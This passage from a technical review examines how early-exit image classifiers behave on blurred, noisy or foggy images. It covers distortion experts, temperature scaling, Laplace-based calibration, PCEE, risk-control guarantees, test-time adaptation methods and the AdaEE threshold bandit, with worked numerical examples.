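The network is a MobileNetV2 with three intermediate classifiers on a local device and the final classifier on a server. The researchers first trained the whole network on clean images from Caltech-256. They then froze the shared layers and trained one new set of classifiers on blurred images and another on noisy ones. Each set includes its own final classifier. Half of the images in every training batch were distorted at a random strength, and the other half were clean.

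A separate convolutional network, the detector, uses an image's Fourier spectrum, which describes how much coarse and fine detail the image contains, to classify it as clean, blurred or noisy. The early-exit network then uses the matching set of classifiers. Handling another type of distortion requires only new classifiers and a retrained detector, whereas some earlier systems stored a complete network for each distortion.

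With a confidence threshold of 0.8, the three sets compared as follows:

| Test images | Most accurate set | Set that classified most images on the device |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Clean |
| Blurred, $\sigma$ from 1 to 4 | Blur | Blur |
| Blurred, $\sigma = 5$ | Blur | Clean, but with many more errors |
| Noisy | Noise | Noise |

The matching experts therefore usually improved accuracy and sent fewer images to the server. The first exit contributed little because its confidence was rarely high enough to stop inference there. The study plots these comparisons without giving exact values.

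At the third exit, the matching experts were right on more than 80% of the images that stopped there, and this figure barely changed as the distortion increased. The figure covers only images that passed a threshold of 0.8, so accuracy across all images may still have varied with the distortion level. The researchers had calibrated each set of experts on validation images with the matching distortion, and good calibration alone would keep accuracy above 80% among the images that passed, even if fewer passed as the blur grew.

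The clean classifiers, by contrast, were calibrated on clean images, so the two sets differ in both training and calibration. Recalibrating the clean classifiers on blurred images, without retraining them, would show how much of the benefit came from each.

The accuracy tests bypassed the detector and used each set of experts separately, so they show the accuracy the system could reach with a perfect detector. Detector mistakes could lower accuracy considerably, because the blur experts did poorly on noisy images. In a hypothetical case, the blur experts score 70% on blurred images, the clean classifiers 55% and the noise experts 40%. If the detector mistakes 20% of the blurred images for noisy ones, accuracy falls from 70% to 64%. If it mistakes half of them, accuracy falls to 55%, the same as with the clean classifiers. The study does not report how often the detector was right.

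The test of response times did include the detector's running time. The system was still faster than an ordinary early-exit network, especially at intermediate levels of blur and noise, though not always at the strongest blur.

The distortion experts cover only Gaussian blur and Gaussian noise. No set of experts matches a photograph taken in fog, but the detector must still assign it to one of the three categories. An image that is both blurred and noisy goes to the experts for whichever distortion the detector identifies as dominant, although neither set was trained on the combination. The researchers suggest training classifiers on mixtures of distortions as a next step.

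These gains are also not comparable with those of AugMix, because the experts were trained on the same types of distortion used in the test, while AugMix excludes the test corruptions from training. Experts are a reasonable choice when an engineer knows which distortion to expect, such as blur from a camera that often loses focus. AugMix is better suited to conditions that are hard to predict.

### Distillation and cascades

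Distillation trains one classifier, the student, to reproduce the class probabilities of a stronger one, the teacher. In an early-exit network, the final classifier can act as the teacher for the intermediate ones, and Kubaty and colleagues cite several papers in which this improved the early predictions.

*Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) combines mixup with distillation between separate networks. On CIFAR-100-C, the student, a MobileNetV2, benefited most on smooth corruptions such as fog and contrast changes. The proposed explanation is that blending two photographs also changes an image smoothly, whereas Gaussian noise adds fine detail unlike anything in a blend. The same training might help intermediate classifiers in fog, but their confidence scores would need checking, given how much mixup raised calibration error on clean images in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues.

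Like an early-exit network, a cascade saves computation on easy images, but it uses two separate networks instead of exits in one. A small network classifies the images it is confident about and passes the rest to a larger one. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) pairs a small convolutional network with a ResNet-18. Both are trained on clean images, and the small one is then trained for another 30 epochs with a loss that treats its correct and incorrect predictions differently.

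The cascade tests use CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, along with sequences of 30 frames in which an image gradually becomes more blurred, noisy or foggy. Testing early-exit networks on such sequences would show how much blur it takes to move an image to a later exit, and whether the predicted label changes before that happens.

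## Correcting confidence scores and guaranteeing error rates

AugMix and expert branches both require new training. Another approach avoids retraining by changing only how the exit rule uses confidence. It needs validation images that the network did not train on. If those images are clean, the correction may not hold for corrupted ones, because corruption can change how confidence relates to accuracy.

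### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects confidence with the temperatures introduced earlier. Each exit $k$ divides its class scores by its own temperature $T_k$:

$$p_{k,c} = \frac{e^{z_{k,c}/T_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_{k,j}/T_k}}$$

Suppose an exit gives three classes the scores 3, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. At a temperature of 2, they are 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The predicted class is the same, but with a threshold of 0.8, the image exits at a temperature of 1 and continues at a temperature of 2.

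In *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, Kubaty and colleagues freeze the trained network and fit a separate temperature for each exit by minimising the cross-entropy loss on validation images.

A temperature that suits clean images can be wrong for blurred ones. Suppose an exit chooses between two classes whose scores always differ by 2.2 on clean images, which gives a confidence of 0.9. If the exit is right on only 80% of these images, a temperature of 1.6 corrects the confidence to 0.8. If blur reduces the difference to 1.8 and the accuracy to 60%, the same temperature gives a confidence of 0.75, which is far too high. Matching the accuracy would take a temperature of 4.4.

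Temperature scaling can even make calibration worse on unfamiliar images. Kubaty and colleagues trained an early-exit ResNet-34 on the photographs in DomainNet, a dataset that shows the same classes in six styles, and tested it on all six. The table shows the network's expected calibration error and accuracy at half of the full compute, before and after temperature scaling.

| Test images | Calibration error | Accuracy |
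|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.21 → 0.02 | 76.3% → 76.9% |
| Clip art | 0.04 → 0.18 | 28.9% → 29.4% |
| Infographics | 0.11 → 0.31 | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Paintings | 0.04 → 0.20 | 26.8% → 26.7% |
| Quick drawings | 0.16 → 0.34 | 1.8% → 1.9% |
| Sketches | 0.04 → 0.23 | 17.3% → 17.5% |

The paper states that temperature scaling lowers the error on unseen styles, but its table shows an increase on all five. A likely explanation is that the network was underconfident on photographs, perhaps because its training included mixup, so the fitted temperatures would have raised its confidence. On the other styles, where accuracy was much lower, the original scores happened to be roughly right and the correction made them too high. Accuracy hardly changed.

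In edge offloading, the temperature also affects how many images go to the server. Kubaty and colleagues cite a 2023 study of calibration and offloading by Pacheco, Couto and Simeone as one of several papers that assume better calibration improves an early-exit network. Suppose an overconfident local exit keeps 700 of 1,000 images and mislabels 140 of them. A higher temperature might leave 500 images above the threshold, with 50 errors. The device then returns fewer wrong labels but offloads 500 images instead of 300, which raises the average time from 170 to 250 milliseconds under the timings from the earlier offloading example.

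### The Laplace approximation and combined predictions

Temperature scaling applies the same correction to every image at an exit. *Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks* (Meronen, Trapp and colleagues, 2024) proposes a correction that varies from image to image.

Many different weights in an exit's last layer would fit the training images almost equally well, and they may lead to different predictions for a new image. The Laplace approximation represents these alternatives as a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained weights. The distribution is wide in directions where changing the weights barely affects the training loss, and narrow where the loss rises sharply. An image with features $\phi$ then has a distribution of class scores:

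$$z \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(W^\top \phi,\ (\phi^\top V \phi)\,U\bigr)$$

Here $W$ contains the trained weights, and $V$ and $U$ come from the curvature of the training loss. The factor $\phi^\top V \phi$ is large when the training images only weakly constrained the weights that matter for these features.

The method draws many sets of scores from this distribution, applies the softmax to each and averages the results. For example, a difference of 2 between the scores of two classes gives a confidence of 0.88, but if the difference is equally likely to be 0 or 4, the average confidence is 0.74.

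With 1,000 classes and 50 samples, doing all the computation for sampling on each image would take about 435 million operations, counting only the terms that depend on the number of classes. Meronen and colleagues do most of this computation in advance, which reduces the count to 100,000.

In principle, the method could lower confidence on corrupted images, because their features may differ from those of the training images. But a noisy image of a cat whose features resemble a dog's, as in the nearest-neighbour example, could still get a narrow distribution of scores and a confident wrong label.

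Meronen and colleagues also combine the predictions of all the exits that an image has reached:

$$p_k^{\text{combined}} = \frac{\sum_{m=1}^{k} w_m\,p_m}{\sum_{m=1}^{k} w_m}$$

The weight $w_m$ is the compute needed to reach exit $m$, so later exits count for more. In their small CIFAR-100 network, the first two exits need 7 and 14 million operations. If these exits give "tiger" probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9, the combined probability is $(7 \times 0.3 + 14 \times 0.9)/21 = 0.7$. Combining them adds very little computation because the network has already made both predictions.

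The experiments cover three sizes of MSDNet on each of three datasets. The table compares the ordinary network's results with those of the full method, averaged over a range of compute budgets.

| Dataset | Size | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Small | 69.3% → 69.8% | 0.182 → 0.017 |
| CIFAR-100 | Medium | 74.1% → 75.0% | 0.190 → 0.026 |
| CIFAR-100 | Large | 75.4% → 76.3% | 0.178 → 0.025 |
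| ImageNet | Small | 68.2% → 68.3% | 0.019 → 0.052 |
| ImageNet | Medium | 72.8% → 73.0% | 0.033 → 0.031 |
| ImageNet | Large | 74.3% → 74.8% | 0.050 → 0.032 |
| Caltech-256 | Small | 61.0% → 61.7% | 0.18 → 0.09 |
| Caltech-256 | Medium | 63.8% → 64.3% | 0.17 → 0.08 |
| Caltech-256 | Large | 64.9% → 65.6% | 0.16 → 0.09 |

The gain in accuracy comes from combining the exits, which alone raised accuracy in all nine networks by 0.1 to 1.3 points. The Laplace approximation alone slightly lowered accuracy in all nine, although it improved calibration. On CIFAR-100, Meronen and colleagues also used the full method only to choose the exit and kept the ordinary network's labels. Accuracy still rose, though by less, so part of the gain comes from better exit decisions.

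The experiments in the published paper use only the ordinary test images of these datasets, so they don't show how the method performs on corrupted images. The method also relies heavily on validation images, which, according to the preprint *Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks* (2023), determine the exit thresholds, the temperatures and the prior variance. The prior variance affects how widely the weights can vary.

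### Replacing confidence with measured accuracy

*Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* takes a more direct approach. Its method, Performance Control Early Exiting (PCEE), uses confidence only to look up how accurate similar predictions were in the past:

1. Before deployment, it runs the validation images through the network and sorts them at each exit into 50 bins by confidence.
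2. It records the share of correct predictions in each bin.
3. When a new image reaches an exit, it finds the bin that matches the image's confidence.
4. The network stops if the recorded accuracy of that bin meets a target $\delta$, and continues otherwise.

The engineer therefore sets one target accuracy for all exits instead of a confidence threshold for each. Some bins contain very few images, so a second version smooths the results by averaging over the 150 validation images with the closest confidence.

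With a target accuracy of 73% on CIFAR-100, a large MSDNet reached 74.0% using the smoothed version of PCEE and 72.7% using an ordinary confidence threshold of 0.73. However, PCEE used 3.0 of the network's eight layers on average and the confidence threshold used 2.4, so the extra computation may explain the difference. On ImageNet, with PCEE's target and the confidence threshold both set to 0.71, the confidence threshold was more accurate (74.9% against 74.2%) and used more layers. PCEE makes it easier to set a network's accuracy in advance, but these comparisons do not show that it improves accuracy for the same amount of computation.

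The target can also be slightly too high on clean images. If the bins at exit 3 include easy validation images that would have left at exit 1, the bins' recorded accuracy will be too high for the harder images that reach exit 3.

Corruption causes a more serious problem when it lowers the accuracy of predictions made at a given confidence. Suppose the target is 80%, and validation images with a confidence of about 0.85 were classified correctly 83% of the time. If blurred images with that confidence are classified correctly only 60% of the time, PCEE still uses the recorded 83% and lets them exit, so 40 of every 100 get a wrong label instead of the expected 17. A drop in confidence alone would be harmless, because the image would fall into a bin with a lower recorded accuracy and the network would continue processing it.

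The paper suggests updating the bins with fresh data or adding an "I don't know" class. Updating the bins requires correct labels for the new images, which are rarely available once a camera is in use.

### Why good calibration can still waste computation

Kubaty and colleagues turn their argument that exit decisions should take later classifiers into account into an exact rule. The ideal decision at exit $m$ is as follows, where $y_e$ is the prediction at exit $e$ and $y$ is the true label:

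$$\text{stop if } y_m = y, \ \text{ or if } y_e \neq y \text{ for every } e \geq m$$

The second condition covers images that no remaining exit can classify correctly. A well-calibrated exit assigns such an image low confidence, so the rest of the network processes it without improving accuracy.

This waste could be large on corrupted images. All exits of Mehra's ResNet-56 misclassified the same 19.9% of CIFAR-10-C images. Stopping those images at the first exit, which uses about 15% of the full compute, would lower average compute by 17 percentage points without reducing accuracy. On clean CIFAR-10, where all exits were wrong on 3.7% of images, the reduction would be only 3 points.

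A small example shows how far calibration and good exit decisions can diverge. Suppose a network has two exits, at 30% and 100% of its compute, and classifies 100 images. Exit 1 is right on 60 of them. Exit 2 is right on the same 60 and on 20 more, and both exits are wrong on the last 20. The table compares three ways exit 1 could assign confidence.

| Confidence at exit 1 | Calibration error | Threshold | Accuracy | Average compute |
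|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for every image | 0 | 0.5 | 60% | 30% |
| 0.6 for every image | 0 | 0.95 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.99 if exit 1 is right, 0.90 if it is wrong | 0.37 | 0.95 | 80% | 58% |
| 0.99 if stopping is ideal, 0.90 if exit 2 would correct the label | 0.37 | 0.95 | 80% | 44% |

The perfectly calibrated exit gives every image the same confidence, so the network must stop all of them or none. The other two exits are badly overconfident, but their scores rank the images usefully. Ranking right answers above wrong ones reduces compute to 58%, and also stopping the images that later layers would still get wrong reduces it to 44%.

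Kubaty and colleagues measure this ordering with an early-exit failure prediction (EEFP) score, the probability that a randomly chosen image that should stop gets a higher confidence than one that should continue. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

They also train a small network at each exit to predict the ideal decision from the five highest class probabilities and the earlier exits' probabilities for the same classes. At a quarter of the full compute, an MSDNet with these networks reached 73.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 71.9% with temperature scaling, even though its calibration error was higher (0.15 versus 0.02).

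Much of the benefit comes from the training target. On Tiny ImageNet, a small network trained to predict the ideal decision reached 50.7% accuracy at a quarter of the compute. The same kind of network trained to predict only whether the current label was right reached 49.1%, close to the 48.9% of temperature scaling.

Changing the temperature can also change how images rank by confidence, which may help explain why a deliberately overconfident MSDNet beat a calibrated one in their earlier test. Suppose image A has class probabilities of 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, and image B has 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20. Image A starts with the higher confidence. At a temperature of 0.3, its confidence rises to 0.59, but image B's rises to 0.77 because B's top class is further ahead of its other classes.

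### What this means for explanations based on calibration

The example above weakens Mehra and colleagues' explanation of premature exits. A network can make ideal exit decisions despite a large calibration error, and poor ones even with no calibration error at all. A higher calibration error on corrupted images is therefore weak evidence that miscalibration caused the bad exits.

A better test would compare each exit's EEFP score on clean and corrupted images. The DomainNet results suggest that the ordering of images can get much worse under a distribution shift. Ordinary confidence scored 0.81 on photographs but only 0.55 to 0.62 on the other five styles. Temperature scaling raised those lower scores by at most 0.02, so it barely helped the network decide which images should exit early. The small networks trained on the ideal decision beat temperature scaling in 10 of 15 comparisons on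 the unfamiliar styles, but mostly by about one point or less. They had also learned only from photographs.

Calibration can still matter when a system keeps a fixed threshold. Comparing networks at equal compute hides this effect, because it allows a different threshold for each network.

### Risk control

Risk control leaves the confidence scores unchanged and looks for a threshold that comes with a statistical guarantee. In *Fast yet Safe*, Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024) adapt it to early-exit networks. For image classification, they limit how many extra errors early exits cause:

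$$R(\lambda) = P(\text{early-exit label is wrong}) - P(\text{final label is wrong})$$

Here $\lambda$ is the confidence threshold. $R$ excludes the final classifier's own errors, so if that classifier mislabels 40% of images, a limit of 5 percentage points on $R$ still allows a total error rate of 45%.

To choose the threshold, the method needs $n$ labelled images, known as the calibration set. It measures the average gap $\hat R(\lambda)$ on them at each candidate threshold, and picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

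$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \leq \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the chosen limit. The extra $1/(n+1)$ allows for the worst possible result on one new image. With 100 calibration images and a limit of 0.05, the calculation might look like this:

| Threshold | Errors with early exits | Errors at the final exit | Left side of the condition | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
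| 0.6 | 31 | 24 | 0.079 | No |
| 0.7 | 29 | 24 | 0.059 | No |
| 0.8 | 28 | 24 | 0.0495 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 26 | 24 | 0.030 | Yes |

The method picks a threshold of 0.8 because a lower threshold saves more computation. If an early exit gets an image right and the final classifier gets it wrong, the image counts as minus one error, so avoiding overthinking lowers the error count.

The guarantee keeps the gap to at most $\varepsilon$ on average over repeated draws of the calibration set, so an unlucky draw can still give a threshold that is too low. A stricter version keeps the gap to at most $\varepsilon$ with a chosen probability, such as 90%, over those draws.

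Jazbec and colleagues tested four early-exit networks on ImageNet with 100 calibration images. With a 5-point limit on the gap, the networks used 61% fewer layers on average under the basic guarantee and 46% fewer under the stricter one. The average gap over 100 random splits of the data stayed within the limit.

The proof assumes that the average loss does not increase from one exit to the next, but the conclusion that raising the threshold cannot widen the gap needs a stronger assumption. Raising the threshold sends only images in a certain range of confidence on to later exits, and those exits could be worse on these images even if they are better overall.

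### How corruption breaks the guarantee

The proof also requires the calibration images and the new image to be drawn independently from the same distribution. Adding the new image to the $n$ calibration images gives a set of $n+1$. Each image in this set was equally likely to be the new one, so the new image's expected loss equals the set's average loss, which the method has kept below $\varepsilon$. A blurred image is not interchangeable with 100 sharp ones, so this step fails and the guarantee no longer applies.

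The noise experiment by Bajpai and colleagues, described earlier, shows how large the violation could be. They did not use risk control, but they measured the same gap at a fixed threshold of 0.6. On clean images, early exits added 5.3 points of error. If 1,000 calibration images gave that result, the threshold would satisfy a limit of 6 points, since $(53 + 1)/1001$ is about 0.054. The gap rose to 9.1 points under the weakest noise and 10.8 under the strongest, both well above the 6-point limit.

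Even if the guarantee held, it would allow many errors on those images. Under the strongest noise, the final classifier misclassified 35.9% of them, so a 6-point limit on the increase in error would permit an error rate of 41.9%. The actual rate with early exits was 46.7%.

Jazbec and colleagues leave distribution shift to future work, but one version of their method could make recalibration easier. It uses the final classifier's predictions in place of true labels and limits how often the early-exit label differs from the final one. An engineer could run the full network on unlabelled images from a foggy camera and use the results to choose a new threshold. The guarantee would hold only while new images came from the same conditions, and it would not cover mistakes that the early and final exits share.

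A calibration set that mixes conditions gives a guarantee only for the average across them. Suppose 90% of the images are clear and 10% are foggy, and early exits add 2 errors per 100 clear images and 20 per 100 foggy images. The average is 3.8 added errors per 100 images, which is within a limit of 5, even though the rate in fog is four times that limit. Limiting the added errors in fog would require a separate calibration set of foggy images.

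## Adapting the network and its thresholds after deployment

The corrections above rely on calibration images that match the conditions of use, but camera images rarely come with labels. Test-time adaptation uses the unlabelled images that arrive after deployment. Some methods adapt the network's layers, which changes the features available to every exit. Others adapt only the exit threshold.

### Replacing the stored normalisation statistics

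Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep each feature on a standard scale. Such a layer turns a feature value $h$ into

$$h' = \gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ is the feature's mean, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned scale and offset. Normally, the network stores the means and variances of its training images and applies them to every later image. Batch-normalisation adaptation replaces them with those of the incoming images and leaves all the learned weights unchanged.

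Suppose a feature that responds to edges has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 on sharp images. An object with strong edges gives a value of 7, which normalises to +1. Blur lowers the mean to 2 and the standard deviation to 1, and the same object gives 3. Normalised with the stored statistics from the sharp images, this value becomes −1, as if the object had weak edges. Normalised with the statistics of the blurred images, it becomes +1. Using the blurred images' statistics can correct for a change in a feature's average or spread, but it cannot restore detail that the blur has removed.

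In the test by Mehra and colleagues mentioned earlier, this adaptation raised accuracy on corrupted images by about 10 points. Underthinking increased slightly, and overthinking did not change. Accuracy was still lower than on clean images, and predictions were almost as inconsistent between exits as before. The intermediate classifiers consist only of pooling and a linear layer, so the adapted layers are all in the main network.

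### Better features without better exit decisions

These results suggest that adaptation improved the features and not the choice of exit. If $u$ and $v$ are the rates of underthinking and overthinking among the images that at least one exit gets right, the earlier equation for the gap to the oracle becomes

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{rule}} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{oracle}} \times (1 - u - v)$$

In the earlier example, the exit rule had 67.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and the oracle had 80.1%, so $u + v$ was about 15.5%. If adaptation raises the rule's accuracy to 77.7% and $u + v$ stays the same, the oracle's accuracy must rise to about 91.9%, which widens the gap from 12.4 to 14.2 points. The oracle would then avoid 64% of the rule's errors, up from 38%, so a better exit rule would help more after adaptation.

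The slight rise in underthinking may come from images that every exit got wrong before adaptation and at least one exit gets right afterward. These images are probably hard, and their first correct exit may be deep in the network. If the exit rule stops them before that exit, underthinking rises even if the rule does no worse on all the other images.

### Tent and its gradient steps

Tent (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) also replaces the means and variances, then adjusts the scales $\gamma$ and offsets $\beta$ by gradient descent to lower the entropy of the network's predictions. These make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. In continuous use, Tent classifies each batch of images before updating, so each update helps only later batches.

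Entropy can be computed without labels, and on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, predictions with lower entropy were more often correct. But a network can always lower its entropy on a single image by giving all the probability to its top class, even if that class is wrong. Tent makes this harder by updating on a whole batch at once, with the same scales and offsets for every image.

The table shows the error of a 26-layer ResNet at the highest corruption severity. In these tests, Tent first adapted the network to the test images, and the network then classified them.

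| Method | Error on CIFAR-10-C | Error on CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.8% | 67.2% |
| New means and variances only | 17.3% | 42.6% |
| Tent | 14.3% | 37.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from updating the means and variances, which requires no gradients. Tent can make a network worse if the network's predictions are already poor. When Wang and colleagues adapted a network trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, its error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

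The gradient steps take time. In *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints*, Alfarra, Itani and colleagues (2024) timed several methods on a ResNet-50 without early exits. Replacing the means and variances did not slow the network measurably, but Tent took about three times as long as ordinary classification. They then tested the methods on a stream of images that keeps arriving during adaptation. While Tent adapts to one batch, the most recently adapted version of the network classifies the next ones without learning from them. Tent's error on ImageNet-C was 57.3% when the stream paused for adaptation and 61.6% when it did not. Both figures are lower than the 68.5% from new means and variances alone and the 82.0% without adaptation.

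Tent has another drawback for an early-exit network, because it trains the network to be more confident. If an engineer chose a confidence threshold of 0.8 before deployment, more images pass it as Tent adapts the network, including images it misclassifies. The entropy rule is affected more directly, since it stops the network when entropy is low, and Tent minimises entropy. The threshold would therefore have to change as the network adapts, and choosing a new one would again require labels.

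### How adaptation conflicts with early exits

Adaptation can use up the computation that early exits save. The earlier three-exit network uses 48% of the full compute on clean images. If a Tent update triples the compute for every image, and the gradients pass only through the layers that each image used, the network uses on average $3 \times 0.48 = 1.44$ times the compute of an ordinary network without exits or adaptation. That is still less than half the compute needed to run Tent on the whole network for every image.

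Adapting less often reduces the cost. Suppose the network runs one batch in every $N$ to the end and updates on it, at a cost of 3 per image, and uses early exits for the rest. The average cost is then

$$0.48 + \frac{3 - 0.48}{N}$$

It falls below 1 when $N$ is at least 5, and it is about 0.73 when $N$ is 10. If corruption has already raised the compute used with early exits to 0.725, $N$ has to be at least 9 for it to fall below 1. The network would then save compute but adapt more slowly when the weather changed.

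Early exits also distort the data available for adaptation, because the deeper layers receive only the images that did not exit earlier. Suppose a feature in a late layer would average 1 on the 60% of images that leave at exit 1 and 3 on the other 40%, giving an overall mean of 1.8. In joint training, every image passes through every layer, so the later classifiers learn from features with 1.8 subtracted. After deployment, the layer receives only the harder images, so the adapted network subtracts their mean of 3 instead. This removes a real difference between easy and hard images as if it were an effect of corruption.

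The deeper layers also have fewer images to learn from. In a batch of 128 where 60% of images leave at exit 1 and 25% at exit 2, only about 19 reach the last layers. Random errors in the estimated means are then about 2.6 times as large as with the full batch. The remaining images may also come mostly from a few difficult classes, in which case the new statistics reflect those classes as well as the fog or noise.

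Many early-exit systems process one image at a time to avoid the delays of larger batches, so batch statistics come from a single image. Running every image in an occasional larger batch through all the layers, as in the calculation above, would reduce both the computation and the distortion. These arguments are based on how the methods work, and the calculations use invented figures. Mehra and colleagues do not specify which images they used to compute the deeper layers' statistics, so their 10-point gain may not carry over to a network that adapts while some images exit early.

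Tests of adaptation methods on ordinary networks cannot establish how those methods affect early-exit networks. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compares batch-normalisation adaptation, Tent and a related method on CIFAR-10-C, using a standard Wide ResNet. *LeanTTA* (2025) reduces the computing resources needed on small devices by adjusting the statistics of selected layers without gradients, but it also uses ordinary networks.

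### Adapting only the exits

Updating the intermediate classifiers and freezing the layers beneath them avoids much of this conflict. *TinyTTA* (Jia, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach on very small devices. It divides a trained network into blocks, attaches an exit to each and retrains the result before deployment. In use, an image leaves at the first exit whose entropy is low enough, and the device updates only the exits. Computing gradients therefore does not require storing the main network's intermediate features, which take up most of the memory in other methods.

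TinyTTA's exits standardise their own weights instead of using batch normalisation, which works equally well with one image or a hundred. In tests on single CIFAR-10-C images at the highest severity, MCUNet, a compact network, had an accuracy of 60.2% without adaptation and 64.3% with TinyTTA. With EcoTTA, a memory-saving method that relies on normalisation layers, its accuracy was 13.1%, little better than guessing.

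On a microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of memory, TinyTTA was also faster than the unadapted network, despite its updates. It took 50.7 milliseconds per image instead of 55.8 and used 11.5 millijoules instead of 12.7, though it needed 123 kilobytes of working memory instead of 83. Early exits can therefore save enough time and energy to offset this limited kind of adaptation, at least on CIFAR-10-C. But the unadapted network had neither the exits nor the retraining, so the 4-point gain in accuracy reflects the exits, the retraining and the updates together. Testing the retrained early-exit network with its updates switched off would isolate the effect of adaptation.

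Leroux, Katare and colleagues (2024), in *Test-time Specialization of Dynamic Neural Networks*, also update only the exits, but for a different kind of shift. Their network classifies images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes but receives mostly images from one group of classes, such as snakes. When an image passes the early exits and stops at a later one, they train the earlier exits using the later exit's prediction as the correct label. They freeze the shared layers because changing them would alter the features that later exits depend on.

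The update took about 1 millisecond on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and similar devices. For snakes, adaptation cut the average time the network needed to reach 74% accuracy from 38 to 27 milliseconds per image. The network became slightly less efficient on other classes. Leroux and colleagues used only clean images and did not set out to correct for corruption.

This method would not detect underthinking on corrupted images, because an image that stops at exit 1 with a confident wrong label never reaches a later exit and so produces no correction. The later exits are also less accurate on corrupted images, so some of the labels they pass back would be wrong.

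### Learning the threshold with AdaEE

Pacheco and colleagues leave the network unchanged and adapt only the threshold. Their algorithm, AdaEE, is for a network with one intermediate classifier on a local device and the remaining layers on a server. It treats the choice of threshold as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which the best of several options, called arms, has to be found by trying them. The arms are the eleven thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

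For each image, AdaEE picks a threshold $\alpha$ and compares it with the intermediate classifier's confidence, $C_{\text{mid}}$. If the image continues, the final classifier gives a second confidence, $C_{\text{end}}$, and the more confident of the two predictions becomes the output. The reward is

$$r(\alpha) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } C_{\text{mid}} \geq \alpha \text{ (the image stops)} \\ \max(C_{\text{end}} - C_{\text{mid}},\, 0) - o & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

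The overhead $o$ is a penalty for the resources used by continuing, such as the time for sending the image's features to the server, converted to the same scale as confidence. With an overhead of 0.1, continuing gives a reward of 0.2 if the network's confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.9. If confidence rises only from 0.75 to 0.78, the reward is −0.07, and stopping would have been better.

To choose the next threshold, AdaEE uses the upper-confidence-bound rule:

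$$\alpha_t = \arg\max_{\alpha}\left[\,Q(\alpha) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N(\alpha)}}\,\right]$$

Here $Q(\alpha)$ is the average reward of threshold $\alpha$ so far, $N(\alpha)$ is how often AdaEE has used it, $t$ is the number of images so far, and $c$ controls how much AdaEE explores. The second term favours thresholds with few trials. Suppose that after 1,000 images, with $c = 2$, one threshold has an average reward of 0.05 from 400 trials and another has 0.02 from 50 trials. Their totals are 0.31 and 0.76, so AdaEE tries the second threshold, even though its average reward is lower. As trials accumulate, the second term shrinks and AdaEE chooses mainly by average reward.

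Regret is the total reward lost by not using the best threshold from the start. If $\Delta_\alpha$ is the difference in expected reward between the best threshold and threshold $\alpha$, the expected regret after $n$ images is at most

$$8\sum_{\alpha \neq \alpha^*} \frac{\ln n}{\Delta_\alpha} + \left(\frac{\pi^2}{3} + 1\right)\sum_{\alpha \neq \alpha^*} \Delta_\alpha$$

where $\alpha^*$ is the best threshold and $c$ is at least 2. Because $\ln n$ grows so slowly, the average regret per image approaches zero. The bound is weak in practice, however, when the thresholds have similar rewards. If each of the ten other thresholds is worse by 0.02, the bound for 100,000 images is about 46,000. Using a wrong threshold every single time would cost only 2,000.

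The stronger evidence for convergence is therefore experimental. Pacheco and colleagues ran AdaEE on a MobileNetV2 with 100,000 images drawn at random, with repetition, from the Caltech-256 test set. It typically converged after a few thousand images, with lower cumulative regret than random thresholds or a fixed threshold of 0.8. A camera that takes one picture a minute would need about two days to collect 3,000 images, and conditions such as fog may change in that time.

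AdaEE was about 4 points more accurate than random thresholds but only as accurate as the fixed threshold of 0.8, although Pacheco and colleagues conclude that it outperforms both. Its lower regret could still reflect a better balance between confidence and overhead, but they do not report how many images each method sent to the server.

### Weaknesses of AdaEE's reward

AdaEE's reward depends on confidence, not on whether the predicted label is correct. If the intermediate classifier is right with a confidence of 0.6 and the final one is wrong with a confidence of 0.9, AdaEE receives the same positive reward as if the final classifier had corrected a mistake. The reward is zero for every image that exits early, whether the prediction is right or wrong.

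AdaEE has difficulty with confident mistakes. An image's confidence can rise by at most $1 - C_{\text{mid}}$, so with an overhead of 0.1, the reward for continuing is negative for every image with an intermediate confidence above 0.9. Even if blur made half of these predictions wrong and the final classifier would correct most of the errors, AdaEE would still favour stopping, because the reward depends on confidence rather than correctness.

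The regret tests keep the blur at one level for all 100,000 images, and the regret bound assumes that each threshold's expected reward stays constant. A separate accuracy test starts with sharp images and raises the blur to $\sigma = 0.5$, 0.8 and 1 after 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 images. AdaEE's accuracy settled quickly after each change and again matched that of the fixed threshold, so accuracy alone does not show that AdaEE found better thresholds for the new conditions.

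The algorithm averages all past rewards equally, so old conditions can keep influencing its choices. Suppose a threshold earned an average of 0.10 over 4,000 sharp images, and its expected reward falls to 0.02 when the images become blurred. After another 1,000 uses, its recorded average is still about 0.084. Weighting recent rewards more heavily would speed up the response but make the averages noisier. Pacheco and colleagues leave a realistic deployment with sudden changes for future work.

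### UAT and its reliability score

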